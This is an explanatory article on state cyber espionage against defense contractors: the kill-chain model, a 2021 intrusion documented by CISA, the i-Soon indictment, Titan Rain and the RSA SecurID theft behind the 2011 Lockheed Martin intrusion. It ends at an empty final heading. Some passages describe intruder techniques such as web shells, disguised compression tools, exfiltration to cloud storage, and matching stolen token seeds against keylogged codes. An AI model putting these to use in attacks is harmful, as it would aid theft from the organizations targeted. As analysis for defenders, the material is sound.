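# State cyber espionage against defense contractors: what was stolen, why defenses failed, and what it changed

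## What counts as state cyber espionage against a defense contractor, and how is it known?

In state cyber espionage against defense contractors, people working for a foreign government secretly copy information from the computer networks of companies that design, make or service weapons. The known cases go back to at least 2003. The intruders mostly want designs, test data and other technical files, though they also take contracts and email. A government may hope to use the technical files to save years of development work or to find weak points in weapons it could one day face. An intrusion is any unauthorized entry into a network, whether or not the intruder takes anything. Exfiltration is copying data out of the network. There is often much better evidence that an intrusion happened than of what was taken.

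Espionage differs from sabotage in what the intruder does once inside a network. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper by security analysts at F-35 maker Lockheed Martin, treats stealing data, altering it and making it unavailable as possible goals of the same kind of intrusion. Because the same access serves all of these goals, a theft can also help prepare an attack. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, lists reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States, including one from 2011 and 2012 in which hackers stole information that could be used for sabotage from 23 gas pipeline companies.

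Stealing data from a defense contractor counts as state espionage if a government orders the theft or receives the data, including by buying it from hackers who work for profit. Ordinary criminals break into the same networks by the same means, and it can be hard to tell who ordered or received the data. In March 2025 the US Justice Department (2025) announced charges against two Chinese hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. Prosecutors allege that the pair hacked defense contractors and many other victims for profit, and that only some of their customers had ties to the Chinese government or military.

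An employee who carries documents out for a foreign government commits espionage, but not cyber espionage, because he has not broken into a network. US prosecutors charged Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, in February 2008. By their account, he had acted on Chinese orders since at least 1979 and had taken trade secrets on the Space Shuttle, the Delta IV rocket and the C-17 military transport. Chinese hackers later sought information on the C-17 through Boeing's network. Among the cases of Chinese espionage where CSIS could identify the actor and the aim, 46 percent involved cyber espionage, and 29 percent were attempts to get military technology.

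### One design on many networks

A government buys a fighter or a missile from a prime contractor, the company that signs the main contract and is responsible for the finished product. The prime contractor passes much of the work to major subcontractors, which buy from smaller firms, and so on down to the suppliers of electronic parts and raw materials. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, reports that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce the weapons and other goods the Department of Defense buys. The F-35 alone has 1,900 suppliers, nearly 1,000 of them small businesses, according to Lockheed Martin's *Economic Impact* page.

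Many of these firms need drawings, specifications or software for the parts they make, and they exchange files with the companies above and below them in the supply chain. Data about one aircraft is therefore stored on many corporate networks, and an intruder who cannot get into the prime contractor can try a smaller firm.

Nobody seems to have a full map of those networks. CNAS (2026), another Washington research institute, reports that the average US defense supply chain has five to six tiers, that the Department of Defense loses sight of its suppliers beyond the second, and that prime contractors generally cannot see past the firms they buy from directly. The GAO audit found a similar gap for the F-35. After five years of collecting data, officials knew the country of origin at the first two tiers for 30,000 of about 40,000 parts, but they had such data on less than 10 percent of all the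 suppliers that provide components and raw materials for those parts. GAO examined where parts come from rather than how well their makers protect their computers, but the government also cannot check the network of a supplier it cannot identify.

Governments restrict classified information, which they have formally marked secret, to approved people and to separate networks that do not connect to the public internet. Contractors keep email, accounts, most dealings with suppliers and much of their engineering work on ordinary corporate networks that do connect to it. Most publicly known intrusions were on these unclassified networks. The losses can still be serious, because much technical data on weapons is unclassified but legally protected, under rules for what the US government calls controlled unclassified information (CUI). Claims that hackers obtained classified data need more support.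 A CSIS entry for February 2012 lists the theft of classified information about the F-35's technologies, but it is one line long and does not explain how the thieves reached the information.

### The stages of an intrusion

Hutchins and colleagues divided an intrusion into seven stages. They called this a kill chain, after a US military term for the steps in striking a target, because a failure at any step interrupts the whole sequence.

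1. Reconnaissance: the intruder picks targets and studies them, often from public material such as conference proceedings and mailing lists.
2. Weaponization: the intruder hides a remote-control program in a harmless-looking file, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the victim. From 2004 to 2010 Lockheed Martin's incident team saw this happen mostly through email attachments, websites and USB drives.
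4. Exploitation: a software flaw, or the user's own click, sets the hidden code running.
5. Installation: the code gives the intruder a lasting presence on the machine.
6. Command and control: the machine calls out to a server that the intruder controls, and a person starts giving it orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the operation was for, typically collecting, encrypting and extracting data.

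Attackers often use spear phishing, a deceptive message written to get a particular person to reveal a password or open malicious software. The US Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) against staff of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, describes company rules that barred employees from sending messages in batches and required them to chat with a target before sending a link. In May 2018 a former i-Soon employee sent links to fake sign-in pages to about 63 accounts at the US Department of Commerce and its trade agency. The attempt failed, partly because the trade agency required a second proof of identity besides the password.

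The seven stages give little detail on what happens after entry, because the last stage has to cover nearly all of it. *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (2022) provides that detail for a single case. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the advisory with the FBI and the National Security Agency after helping an unnamed defense company deal with an intrusion.

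Intruders had reached the company's email server by mid-January 2021, but investigators could not establish how. Within four hours the intruders had searched mailboxes and used an administrator's account. They returned in early February and over three days explored the network with typed commands and gathered files from shared drives, including sensitive contract information. They used WinRAR, an ordinary compression program they had renamed to look like other software, to pack the files into pieces of about three megabytes.

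The intruders widened their access with Impacket, a free toolkit for running commands on other machines in a network. They used it and some stolen passwords to take over an account that served the company's multifunction office devices, then gave that account permission to open other people's mailboxes. They named the permission "Journaling-Logs", which an administrator might easily overlook. They also logged in with a former employee's account.

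In March the intruders set up several ways to get back in. They exploited four flaws in the email server to install 17 web shells, small hidden programs that let an outsider run commands on a server, and put other malware on three machines. They last stole files on a large scale from late July to mid-October, using a program called CovalentStealer. The program, set up with the company's file locations and passwords, encrypted documents and sent them to a folder on Microsoft's OneDrive cloud service. The intruders scheduled the transfers to blend in with normal traffic. They worked through rented servers and commercial privacy services, so the company's logs mostly showed a hosting firm's addresses. They kept their access until mid-January 2022, about two months after CISA had begun its response.

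The case qualifies the claim by Hutchins and colleagues that a single successful countermeasure breaks the chain. The claim is plausible up to the moment of entry, but after March 2021 the intruders had web shells, other malware and several valid accounts, and removing any one of these would have left them the others. The point of entry is also unknown, and Hutchins and colleagues point out that defenders who cannot reconstruct how an intruder got in cannot block that route the next time.

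### Who does the hacking

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded group that pursues chosen targets over months or years. The term usually, but not always, refers to a state actor, according to The CyberWire, a security news service.

Some of these groups are military units. In February 2013, security researchers linked Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to intrusions at 115 US victims since 2006, including aerospace organizations. CSIS also attributes a 2010 intrusion to the PLA. The hackers took documents, flight details and passwords from a contractor in the reserve air fleet, through which civilian airlines support the US military. Civilian agencies that handle foreign intelligence, such as China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), do similar work.

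Both ministries also hire private firms, and the i-Soon indictment is the fullest official account of this work. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon, founded in Shanghai around 2010 and at times employing more than 100 people, dealt with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, some of which operated independently of one another. According to the indictment, it charged the equivalent of roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more for analyzing the contents. The ministries ordered some of the break-ins. The firm carried out others on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. After taking emails from the New York State Assembly in 2022, for example, its staff offered them to several MSS offices. In internal documents, the firm called the work "penetration testing", the normal term for an authorized security check.

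The indictment does not name any defense contractor as a victim. Its closest allegations concern a failed attempt in 2017 to access more than 100 email accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and an Indian foreign ministry inbox that an i-Soon executive advertised as containing information about a US military capability. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Town and Country Today, noted that earlier leaked i-Soon files showed many targets in places such as India, Taiwan and Mongolia but little on the United States. The alleged targets of Yin and Zhou did include defense contractors, and prosecutors say Zhou used i-Soon to sell data that Yin had stolen.

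CSIS counts 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. It says these far outnumber cases involving any other country, including Russia, but its list covers only China and so cannot support the comparison. In CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (2022), US agencies reported that Russia regularly targeted companies cleared to handle classified information from at least January 2020 to February 2022. Western governments have also accused North Korea and Iran of similar espionage, and China accuses the United States of hacking it.

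### How investigators name a culprit

Attribution means judging, from evidence, who carried out an intrusion and for whom. Analysts start with the traces an intruder leaves, which Hutchins and colleagues sort into three kinds: simple facts, such as an internet address; values computed from data, such as a file's digital fingerprint; and patterns of behavior that combine the two. Intruders reuse tools and servers because building or renting new ones for each operation would be too expensive. This reuse lets analysts connect separate intrusions into one campaign by one group.

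To identify the people or government behind a hacking group, investigators need records from outside the victim's network. In the i-Soon case, prosecutors point to internet domains registered in the name of the firm's chief executive and to an employee's email address linked to a website used for hacking. In the case against Yin, they allege that he and his partners set up the account that controlled the servers used to break into the US Treasury in late 2024.

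Attribution can go wrong in several ways. i-Soon sold its hacking software to the two ministries and trained police officers to hack without its help, so a trace of an i-Soon tool does not establish who used it. Even when the intruder is correctly identified, the client may remain unknown. The man behind the 2018 Commerce Department attempt had already left i-Soon, and the indictment does not identify a ministry that asked for it. Several intruders may also share one network, as CISA thought likely at the defense company, which makes it harder to tell who left which traces. Inconsistent names add to the confusion, since private researchers use at least eight other names for Yin and Zhou's group, APT27, including Emissary Panda and Silk Typhoon. A skilled intruder can also imitate someone else. CISA did not attribute the 2021 intrusion to any state, despite the technical detail it had.

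### How strong the evidence is

The public record mixes sources of very different quality. In rough order of strength:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Facts admitted in a guilty plea or proved in court | Who did it, how, and at least part of what they took | Rare, and limited to what prosecutors chose to charge |
| Official inquiries and technical advisories | How the intruders moved, how long they stayed, which defenses failed | Often silent on the victim, the files or the state |
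| Company statements | That an intrusion happened, and when the company noticed | The company has legal and commercial reasons to play down the loss |
| Security firms' reports | Links between intrusions at many victims | The firms sell protection, and outsiders often cannot see the underlying data |
| Anonymous officials quoted in the press | Sometimes the only account of what was stolen | Outsiders cannot check it, and the official may have a motive |

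An indictment belongs below the top row because a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side. The Justice Department describes the details in the March 2025 cases as "merely allegations". All twelve defendants were at large when it announced the charges, so a court may never test them. The ranking also depends on the question. A guilty plea is the best evidence of who was responsible, but a technical advisory like CISA's may well be more useful for showing how an intruder got from an email server to the shared drives.

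CSIS lists some incidents twice, which can make a claim look better supported than it is. The theft of Space Shuttle Discovery data from NASA networks appears in the same words under April 2005 and April 2006. The pipeline case also appears twice, attributed in one entry to Chinese hackers and in the other to "cyber criminals", with forensic data suggesting an origin in China. Duplicates inflate the count, but secrecy lowers it, probably by much more. CSIS calls its list incomplete and expects it to understate the problem. It also warns that the rise in cases after 2009 could reflect more spying or just more reporting.

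These sources cover only thefts that someone detected. The intruders in the public cases left enough traces to be found, and there is no way to know how closely they resemble intruders who did not.

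## What was taken in the Titan Rain intrusions of 2003–2006?

Titan Rain is the US government's code name for a series of intrusions into American military, government and contractor networks. Investigators traced the intrusions to southern China. The intruders broke into Lockheed Martin in September 2003 and, some months later, into Sandia National Laboratories, which designs much of the US nuclear arsenal and was then run by a Lockheed Martin subsidiary. They also entered networks at NASA, the World Bank and Redstone Arsenal, the Alabama base that houses the Army's aviation and missile command. Most of the detail comes from Thornburgh's *The Invasion of the Chinese Cyberspies* (2005), an investigation for Time magazine. His main source was Shawn Carpenter, an analyst who protected Sandia's networks.

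The campaign's end is less certain than its start. Government analysts said in August 2005 that the attacks were continuing and becoming more frequent. *Titan Rain*, an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' database of cyber operations, reports that the British part of the campaign continued as late as 2007.

### How the intruders worked

Time's *Inside the Chinese Hack Attack* describes how, on the night of November 1, 2004, the intruders used a modified version of a simple scanning program to search large military networks for computers with flaws they could exploit later. At 10:23 p.m. Pacific time, they found vulnerabilities at an Army engineering command in Arizona. Three hours later, they found the same flaw at the Defense Information Systems Agency in Virginia. Before 5 a.m., they had also reached a Navy center in San Diego and an Army space and strategic defense installation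 in Huntsville, Alabama.

The article does not report any files stolen from these four sites. Its source, a former government network analyst, was virtually certain that the intruders returned within a day or two to copy data, as they had on dozens of military networks before. This inference from their past behavior is reasonable but unconfirmed.

Carpenter told Thornburgh that a whole theft took 10 to 30 minutes. The intruders took over a hidden section of a hard drive, compressed as many files as possible and immediately sent them to computers in South Korea, Hong Kong or Taiwan. From there they moved the files to mainland China. They then erased their traces and left a small, almost undetectable program that let them back in whenever they wanted.

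The military worried about this continuing access as much as about the theft. In November 2003 a government alert warned that a trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one, had infected hundreds of Defense Department computers. The trojan gave "an unknown adversary" control of the machines and possibly the ability to shut them down. A person close to the investigation told Thornburgh that this was an early sign of Titan Rain.

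### The stolen files

Public accounts identify four sets of files:

| Files | Taken from | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications for the mission-planning system of Army helicopters | Redstone Arsenal | Unclassified |
| FalconView 3.2, flight-planning software used by the Army and Air Force | Redstone Arsenal | Unclassified |
| Hundreds of pages of schematics and project information on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, covering propulsion, solar panels and fuel tanks | Unknown | Unclassified, marked export controlled and proprietary to Lockheed Martin |
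| Documents about troop movements and body armor | Unknown | Not stated |

Thornburgh reported the first three sets. Carpenter described the markings on the orbiter files in an interview with Vijayan (2007), *Reverse hacker describes ordeal*, in the trade publication Computerworld. The fourth set came up at the trial of Carpenter's lawsuit against Sandia, which the Albuquerque Journal covered in *Sandia Hacker Gets $4 Million* (2007).

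Thornburgh wrote that none of the files known to be stolen at that point were classified, but that many fell under strict export-control laws, which barred sending them abroad without a US license. He did not say which ones. The orbiter papers are the only set with a reported export marking, though the helicopter specifications and the flight-planning software were plainly sensitive too. Officials told the Washington Post's Graham (2005), for *Hackers' Chinese Staging Ground*, that the intruders had not compromised any classified systems, so the reference to stolen "classified documents" in Vijayan's introduction is probably a mistake.

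Carpenter found the orbiter papers on a server in South Korea. They were marked as Lockheed Martin's property, but the intruders could have copied them from Lockheed Martin, NASA, or any other organization that had them for its work on the orbiter.

The biggest gap in these accounts is that none lists what the intruders took from the two contractors, Lockheed Martin in September 2003 and Sandia the following year. The accounts also don't give the total volume of data stolen in the campaign or indicate that either company published an assessment of its losses.

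Officials disagreed about how serious the losses were. One told Graham that the scope was "surprisingly big", while another said the attacks were numerous but "not the biggest thing going on out there." The Pentagon's figures give some reason not to overstate the losses. It counted about 79,000 attempted intrusions from all sources in 2004. About 1,300 gained access to a Defense Department computer, in the vast majority of cases one it considered low risk. But these figures exclude contractors, and an official warned Graham that seemingly harmless information from several sources could be combined into useful intelligence.

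### Carpenter's trail to Guangdong

Carpenter helped investigate the Lockheed Martin break-in, and when a very similar attack hit Sandia, he compared notes with a counterpart in Army cyberintelligence. He then began tracing the intruders back through the computers they had hijacked. Security staff call this back-hacking, and it involves breaking into other people's machines. Carpenter had done it before as part of his job. He told Vijayan that his earlier reports to Sandia and the Department of Energy openly described using intruders' passwords to enter systems in Brazil and China and copy their tools.

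In late May 2004 he found the South Korean server with the orbiter files. Some of the stolen documents carried the name of Sandia's parent company. By his account, he asked his supervisor and Sandia's information security manager how to warn the organizations that had lost data, and they told him that Sandia cared only about its own computers and forbade him to share the information.

Carpenter took the material to the Army anyway and kept tracing the intruders at night from his home. He traced them to three routers in Guangdong province, each of which connected a local network to the internet. He installed code on the main router to email an anonymous account every time the router made a connection, and received almost 23,000 messages in two weeks. He estimated that each router served six to ten workstations, 18 to 30 in total, and that people staffed them around the clock.

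Federal rules bar military intelligence officers from working with US civilians, so by October 2004 the Army had passed Carpenter to the FBI. He says he was a confidential informant there for the next five months. Within a couple of weeks, his FBI contacts asked him to stop entering foreign computers until they had more authorization, but they kept accepting his technical analyses. One agent told him his information was going into eight open cases. The FBI was also investigating Carpenter himself, because US law forbids Americans to hack into foreign computers, whatever their reasons. Prosecutors declined to charge him. In March 2005 his contacts stopped communicating with him, and he says they never asked for the passwords that would have let them resume tracing the intruders from the Guangdong router.

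### The dismissal and the lawsuit

Sandia learned the full extent of Carpenter's work when the FBI spoke to its counterintelligence staff. Less than three months later, in January 2005, Sandia fired him. According to FCW's *Sandia backhacker wins $4.3 million judgment against Sandia Labs* (2007), the stated grounds were insubordination and the use of Sandia information outside the laboratory. He also lost his security clearance, but later regained it. Sandia maintained that employees who cross clear boundaries in a national security setting must face consequences.

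Carpenter thought Sandia had a different motive. He told Vijayan that managers wanted to avoid scrutiny from outside investigators, who would have asked how Sandia obtained the data. The boundaries were also less clear than Sandia claimed. He gave Thornburgh an internal memo from March 2004 that told Carpenter and his colleagues to think like "World Class Hackers" and retrieve the tools that attackers had used against Sandia.

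Carpenter sued Sandia for wrongful termination and defamation. In February 2007 a New Mexico jury awarded him $387,537 for lost wages, benefits and emotional distress, plus $4.3 million in punitive damages, though his lawyers had asked for only $2 million. The jury forewoman told the Albuquerque Journal that Sandia had no adequate policy on hacking and had kept no proper record of how it decided to fire him. One juror voted against holding Sandia liable because she thought Carpenter had not done all he could to get authorization before going outside the company, but she also called Sandia "lax" about following up when he told supervisors that he was working with another agency. Sandia failed to get the verdict overturned in the trial court and appealed, then dropped the appeal and settled in October 2007.

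The jury decided whether Sandia had treated Carpenter lawfully and did not have to decide who the intruders were. Testimony at the trial covered attacks on Sandia from Brazil, Italy and Romania as well as China. When FCW asked whether the Chinese attacks were state-sponsored, Carpenter's lawyer declined to say.

### Was it the Chinese state?

The routers are the best public evidence that the intrusions came from China. The Pentagon already knew that more scans of its networks came from China than from any other country. But Lt. Col. Mike VanPutte, a senior officer in the task force that ran those networks, told Graham that this showed only "the last hop" before the target. Hackers elsewhere could easily route their attacks through China's many poorly protected computers. Carpenter's evidence goes further because he says he reached the point where a local network joined the internet and watched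 the traffic there. Even that doesn't establish who employed the hackers. Someone in another country could also have hijacked a computer on that local network and worked through it.

Other arguments relied on the intruders' behavior. An analyst at a major defense contractor, who had studied Titan Rain since 2003, told Thornburgh that he believed a state sponsored the campaign because it was so long and well organized, though this was hard to prove. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, was more confident. In AFP's *Hacker Attacks In US Linked To Chinese Military* (2005), he argued that only a military organization could show such "intense discipline". This argument is weak because prosecutors in later cases have described private Chinese hackers who broke into defense contractors for profit, so a disciplined, well-organized campaign need not be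 military.

The U.S. government had not publicly concluded who was behind the intrusions. Graham reported that some Pentagon officials were convinced the Chinese government was involved, while other analysts thought unrelated hackers were using Chinese networks as cover. Senior officials at three agencies told Thornburgh they did not yet know whether the spying was official, a private job or the work of many independent people. China's government called the accusations "totally groundless" and, according to a law enforcement official, did not cooperate with the investigation.

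Some later summaries name Unit 61398, the PLA hacking unit in Shanghai, and cite the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council's entry does not mention any PLA unit. It says that Chinese state-sponsored actors "are suspected", although it also calls Titan Rain the first Chinese state-sponsored espionage to become public. The location and dates do not support the Unit 61398 theory either. The routers Carpenter identified were in Guangdong, far from Shanghai, and the earliest intrusions linked to the unit date from 2006. Neither fact rules the unit out, since it could have worked from several places and been active before researchers noticed it.

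It is also unclear which intrusions belong to the campaign. Two US analysts told Thornburgh that public alerts issued in June 2005 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand referred to related activity. Paller thought the British attacks seemed to use different techniques, according to a copy of the AFP story on the Information Security News mailing list.

The public accounts do not identify anyone who worked behind the routers, an agency that directed them, or a weapons program that received the files. A Chinese state operation is plausible and fits the choice of targets, but the published evidence for where the intrusions came from is much stronger than the evidence for who sponsored them.

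### How much depends on one investigator

Sources other than Carpenter also described the campaign. Graham's article, which appeared before Thornburgh's, does not mention Carpenter. Four anonymous officials, speaking separately, gave Graham the code name, said the intrusions went back two or three years, and described breaches of hundreds of unclassified networks. One said the victims included defense contractors. Nextgov's *You read it here first* (2005) pointed out that Federal Computer Week had reported Chinese attacks on Defense Department networks even earlier, on August 22, 2005. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the news reports "spotty, and more than a little sensationalist", but he also wrote that he knew people in the investigation and that the attackers were very well organized.

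The specific details, including the speed of the thefts, the three routers, the number of workstations and the contents of the South Korean server, all come from Carpenter's account. Thornburgh did obtain documents showing intrusions at Redstone Arsenal, NASA and the World Bank. He also had a letter in which the FBI's counterintelligence chief said the bureau was "aggressively pursuing" Carpenter's leads. The letter makes it likely that the FBI took his findings seriously, but it does not confirm any of them.

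Later coverage adds little for its volume. In a December 2005 radio broadcast carried by Michigan Public (2005), Paller described the Arizona and Virginia scans, giving the same places and times that Time magazine had published in August. At the trial, Carpenter's lawyers showed the jury many examples of his earlier back-hacking to prove that Sandia had known about his methods. Reports of the verdict do not mention any independent check of what he found in Guangdong.

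## How did a theft from RSA in 2011 lead to an intrusion at Lockheed Martin?

In March 2011 intruders broke into the network of RSA, an American security firm, and copied data about SecurID, its device that many companies used to check who was logging in. In May someone used the stolen data to help get into Lockheed Martin's network. Both companies confirmed the link. Lockheed Martin says it stopped the intruder before any important data left, but all public accounts of this come from the company.

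The 2011 intruder got into Lockheed Martin partly by exploiting a security product that the company had bought to keep intruders out. The Titan Rain intruders, who broke in eight years earlier, had exploited weaknesses in ordinary networks.

### How a SecurID token works

A SecurID token is a small device, often carried on a key ring, that displays a new number about once a minute. An employee who logs in from home types a user name, a PIN and the current number. This is two-factor authentication, because the employee must know the PIN and hold the token.

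Each token contains a seed, a random secret number stored in it at the factory, and the employer's login server has a copy. Both apply the same formula to the seed and the current time, so they produce the same code without communicating.

A simplified example shows why the seed matters. Suppose the formula multiplies the seed by the number of minutes since an agreed start and keeps the last six digits. At minute 52,604, a token with the seed 7,391 computes 7,391 × 52,604 = 388,796,164 and displays 796164. The server does the same calculation and accepts the code. A minute later, the code is 803555. Anyone who knows the seed can work out both codes with a clock and a calculator. The real formula has to scramble its inputs far more thoroughly, because with this one, anyone who saw two consecutive codes could subtract the first from the second to get the seed.

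A thief with a list of seeds still needs an employee's user name, their PIN, and knowledge of which seed belongs to their token. The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* compared the stolen data to a huge ring of keys with no sign of which doors they open.

Route Fifty's *RSA confirms its tokens used in Lockheed hack* describes how a thief could work out which stolen seed belongs to an employee's token. A keylogger, a program that records what someone types, captures the employee's user name, PIN and a few codes. The thief then computes the codes each stolen seed would have produced at those moments and looks for a match. If the list covered all of the estimated 40 million tokens in use, about 40 wrong seeds would match one six-digit code by chance, but almost certainly none would also match a second. Although the captured codes expire within a minute, the thief can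 use the matching seed to generate new ones for as long as the employee keeps the token.

### The break-in at RSA

RSA published its first account of the break-in on April 1, 2011, in a blog post by Uri Rivner, one of its managers. According to Dark Reading's *RSA SecureID Attack Began With Excel File Rigged With Flash Zero-Day*, the intruders sent emails titled "2011 Recruitment Plan" to two small groups of low-level employees. One employee retrieved the message from the junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet. Rivner later said that only four people had received the emails, according to eWeek's *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*.

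The intruders sent RSA a crude email with a forged sender at a recruiting website and one line asking the reader to open the attached spreadsheet, according to F-Secure, a security firm whose findings Schneier relayed in *Details of the RSA Hack*. The spreadsheet was blank except for an "X", but it also contained a hidden object that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe's Flash software. The object installed Poison Ivy, a remote-control program that F-Secure said gave the intruders the same access to shared drives as the employee who opened the file. They then widened their access and sent SecurID files to a machine at a hosting company.

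Ten years later, two former RSA executives, Sam Curry and Dave Castignola, gave their account of the breach on the podcast Malicious Life (*Season 3 / Episode 116*). Castignola recalled that an employee saw an odd stream of data leaving the network and shut down production systems partway through the transfer. Investigators found that the intruders had taken an encrypted file containing secret SecurID material, but could not tell whether the intruders also had the decryption key.

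RSA's managers met on March 16 to decide what to do. One pointed out that no law or contract required them to say anything. Art Coviello, the executive chairman, insisted on going public, and RSA announced the breach the next day, about 21 hours after the managers had concluded that it had happened.

In the second episode of Levi's *RSA Breach*, Curry said the intruders had first hacked a recruiting partner with weaker security and exploited its regular exchange of spreadsheets with RSA. RSA had not made either detail public. His account does not quite fit F-Secure's finding that the sender's address was forged, since an intruder can forge an address without hacking anyone.

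Curry also said that two groups from China had been in RSA's network. One had about eight people of modest skill who worked office hours almost exactly 12 hours apart from RSA's and took regular lunch breaks. The other was much more skilled and had hacked the first. He said the working hours were RSA's first clue to who the intruders were. Those hours fit China, but other places share its time zone, and Curry gave no technical evidence on the podcast.

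### Did the thieves get usable seeds?

RSA did not say publicly what the intruders had copied. In March 2011 the security firm Sophos listed several possibilities, including the seeds, records of which customers had which tokens, and the source code of the login server. Sophos advised customers to assume the worst.

Curry now thinks the theft was "probably a non-event". Intruders attacked RSA again about five weeks after the first breach and failed, he said, only because much of the network was still shut down. His colleagues first assumed the intruders wanted the rest of the half-copied file. In October 2011 RSA found evidence that the intruders had probably come back for the key, which implied that they had never been able to read what they had stolen. RSA decided not to announce this because customers had already replaced their tokens and more publicity could do more harm.

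This is hard to reconcile with RSA's June letter to customers, which appears in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011). In it, Coviello wrote that RSA had confirmed on June 2 that the stolen information played a part in the attack on Lockheed Martin. An encrypted file would not have helped the intruders much if they could not open it. They may have used something else they took from RSA, such as customer records, or obtained the key some other way before May.

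The June confirmation is stronger evidence than Curry's recollection because RSA and Lockheed Martin both made the link at the time, even though RSA had strong commercial reasons not to. Coviello did not withdraw it in October, when he told a congressional committee that RSA knew of one case in which the stolen information had reportedly been a factor in an attack on another organization (Coviello, 2011, *Written Testimony*). This does not prove that the intruders had working seeds, but that remains the simplest explanation.

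### The intrusion at Lockheed Martin

Lockheed Martin detected the intruder on May 21 and cut off remote access to its network that day or the next. Dark Reading reported that the company told remote workers to come into its offices for at least a week, promised them new tokens and had all 133,000 employees reset their passwords. On May 28 it publicly confirmed a "significant and tenacious" attack. It said it had noticed the attack "almost immediately" and that the intruder had not compromised any customer, program or employee data. In a later email to reporters, it called the RSA theft "a direct contributing factor" and said it was replacing 45,000 tokens.

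Steve Adegbite, Lockheed Martin's director of cybersecurity, gave a fuller account at a conference in February 2013. According to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013), the intruder had logged in with the valid credentials of one of the company's business partners, including the code from a SecurID token. "We almost missed it," Adegbite said. His team at first took the intruder for a new member of the department.

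The intruder then set off alarms by trying to reach data unrelated to the partner's work. Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin* reports that the team watched for a while before shutting the intruder out, and that the attackers had first compromised a Lockheed Martin supplier. If Curry is right about the recruiting firm, they had gone through three other companies to reach Lockheed Martin.

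Adegbite dated the events only to "around May or early June", but he was almost certainly describing the May intrusion, because the details match closely. His account that the team almost missed the intruder conflicts with the company's claim that it detected the attack "almost immediately", unless the near miss lasted only hours.

Lockheed Martin's descriptions of the outcome also vary. In May 2011 it said that certain kinds of data had not been compromised. The Register took this to mean that the intruder had not reached *important* data. Adegbite said "No information was lost", but he also described an intruder "trying to pull data in stages". Threatpost wrote that the team acted before any *sensitive* data left. These statements are all compatible with the theft of some minor files. The company may have lost nothing of value, but it has not published logs or an outside review that would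 let anyone check.

### Reports about L-3 and Northrop Grumman

The evidence that two other contractors were victims of the RSA theft is much weaker. Both were in the news in the same weeks as Lockheed Martin, and many later summaries list all three as victims.

| Company | What the company or RSA said publicly | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | An intruder got in, and data stolen from RSA contributed | A keylogger probably captured a user's login details |
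| L-3 Communications | L-3 had resolved an incident | A leaked memo described attacks that used the RSA data |
| Northrop Grumman | No comment on whether it was a target | It cut remote access on May 26 and reset all passwords |

On April 6, more than six weeks before Lockheed Martin detected its intruder, an L-3 executive told staff in a memo later obtained by Wired that attackers were actively targeting the company by "leveraging the compromised information". The executive did not explain how L-3 knew this or whether anyone had got in. eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens* (2011) acknowledged both gaps, although its title states that L-3 was hacked.

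The Northrop Grumman story comes from one unnamed employee, who told Fox News about the sudden shutdown and guessed at the reason (*Northrop Grumman May Have Been Hit by Cyberattack, Source Says*). The shutdown might have been a precaution after the company heard about Lockheed Martin. eWeek cited a Computerworld report that Northrop Grumman had switched to another vendor's tokens immediately after the RSA breach. If so, stolen SecurID data would have been of little use against it in May.

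### Lockheed Martin's kill chain

Lockheed Martin credited its defense to the kill chain, a seven-stage model of an intrusion developed by its analysts. Hutchins and colleagues argued that attackers have no built-in advantage over defenders, because a single countermeasure is supposed to break the chain. Their grid lists the seven stages down the side and six defensive actions across the top: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. An empty square shows where the company may need to spend money.

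The paper's main evidence is three emails sent to Lockheed Martin staff in March 2009. On March 3, five people received a PDF about an aerospace association's committees. The PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe's software that had no patch yet. The next day, the same sender sent a PDF about a missile defense conference. Both files would have installed the same hidden program. Lockheed Martin blocked them and recorded their features.

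The March 23 email came from a new email address, went to new people and had the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". The attached PowerPoint file exploited a flaw that Microsoft did not know about. But the attackers had reused the second email's internet address, the method of hiding the program, the program itself and the server that controlled it. Lockheed Martin blocked the email because of these repeats. The case supports the paper's most useful point, that attackers who change one part of an operation but reuse the rest can be detected, however good the new part is.

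The evidence is still a single campaign, chosen by the company that stopped it, and the paper gives no figures on how often the method fails. The method also depends on attackers repeating themselves. The paper acknowledges that a defender who looks only at what happens after a break-in could miss an attacker who simply changes the hidden program.

The 2011 intrusion shows another weakness in the model, which assumes that an attacker has to get a malicious file or program past the company's defenses. The intruder with the partner's login could enter Lockheed Martin's network without one. The forged email, the Flash flaw and the remote-control program were all used against RSA, and the partner's credentials were probably stolen from a computer outside Lockheed Martin's control. The company therefore had few chances to notice anything until the intruder was inside and looking for files.

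Two Lockheed Martin managers differed on how much an attacker has to get right. IAPP's *In-depth on Incident Response* (2011) quotes Chandra McMahon, the company's security chief, as saying that an attacker "has to be correct every step of the way". Adegbite said in 2013 that an attacker has to be right only once to get information out. He also told the conference that trying to keep everyone out costs too much, whereas Hutchins and colleagues had stressed stopping attackers before they get in.

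Adegbite said part of the defense was a system that blocks even logged-in users from data they have no valid reason to see. A company can restrict access this way without adopting the rest of the kill chain. He said Lockheed Martin had spent millions of dollars on the full method, and he recommended it only to organizations likely to attract advanced persistent threats. That excludes many small suppliers, even though an intruder might come through them.

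### Did RSA's vague disclosure leave customers exposed?

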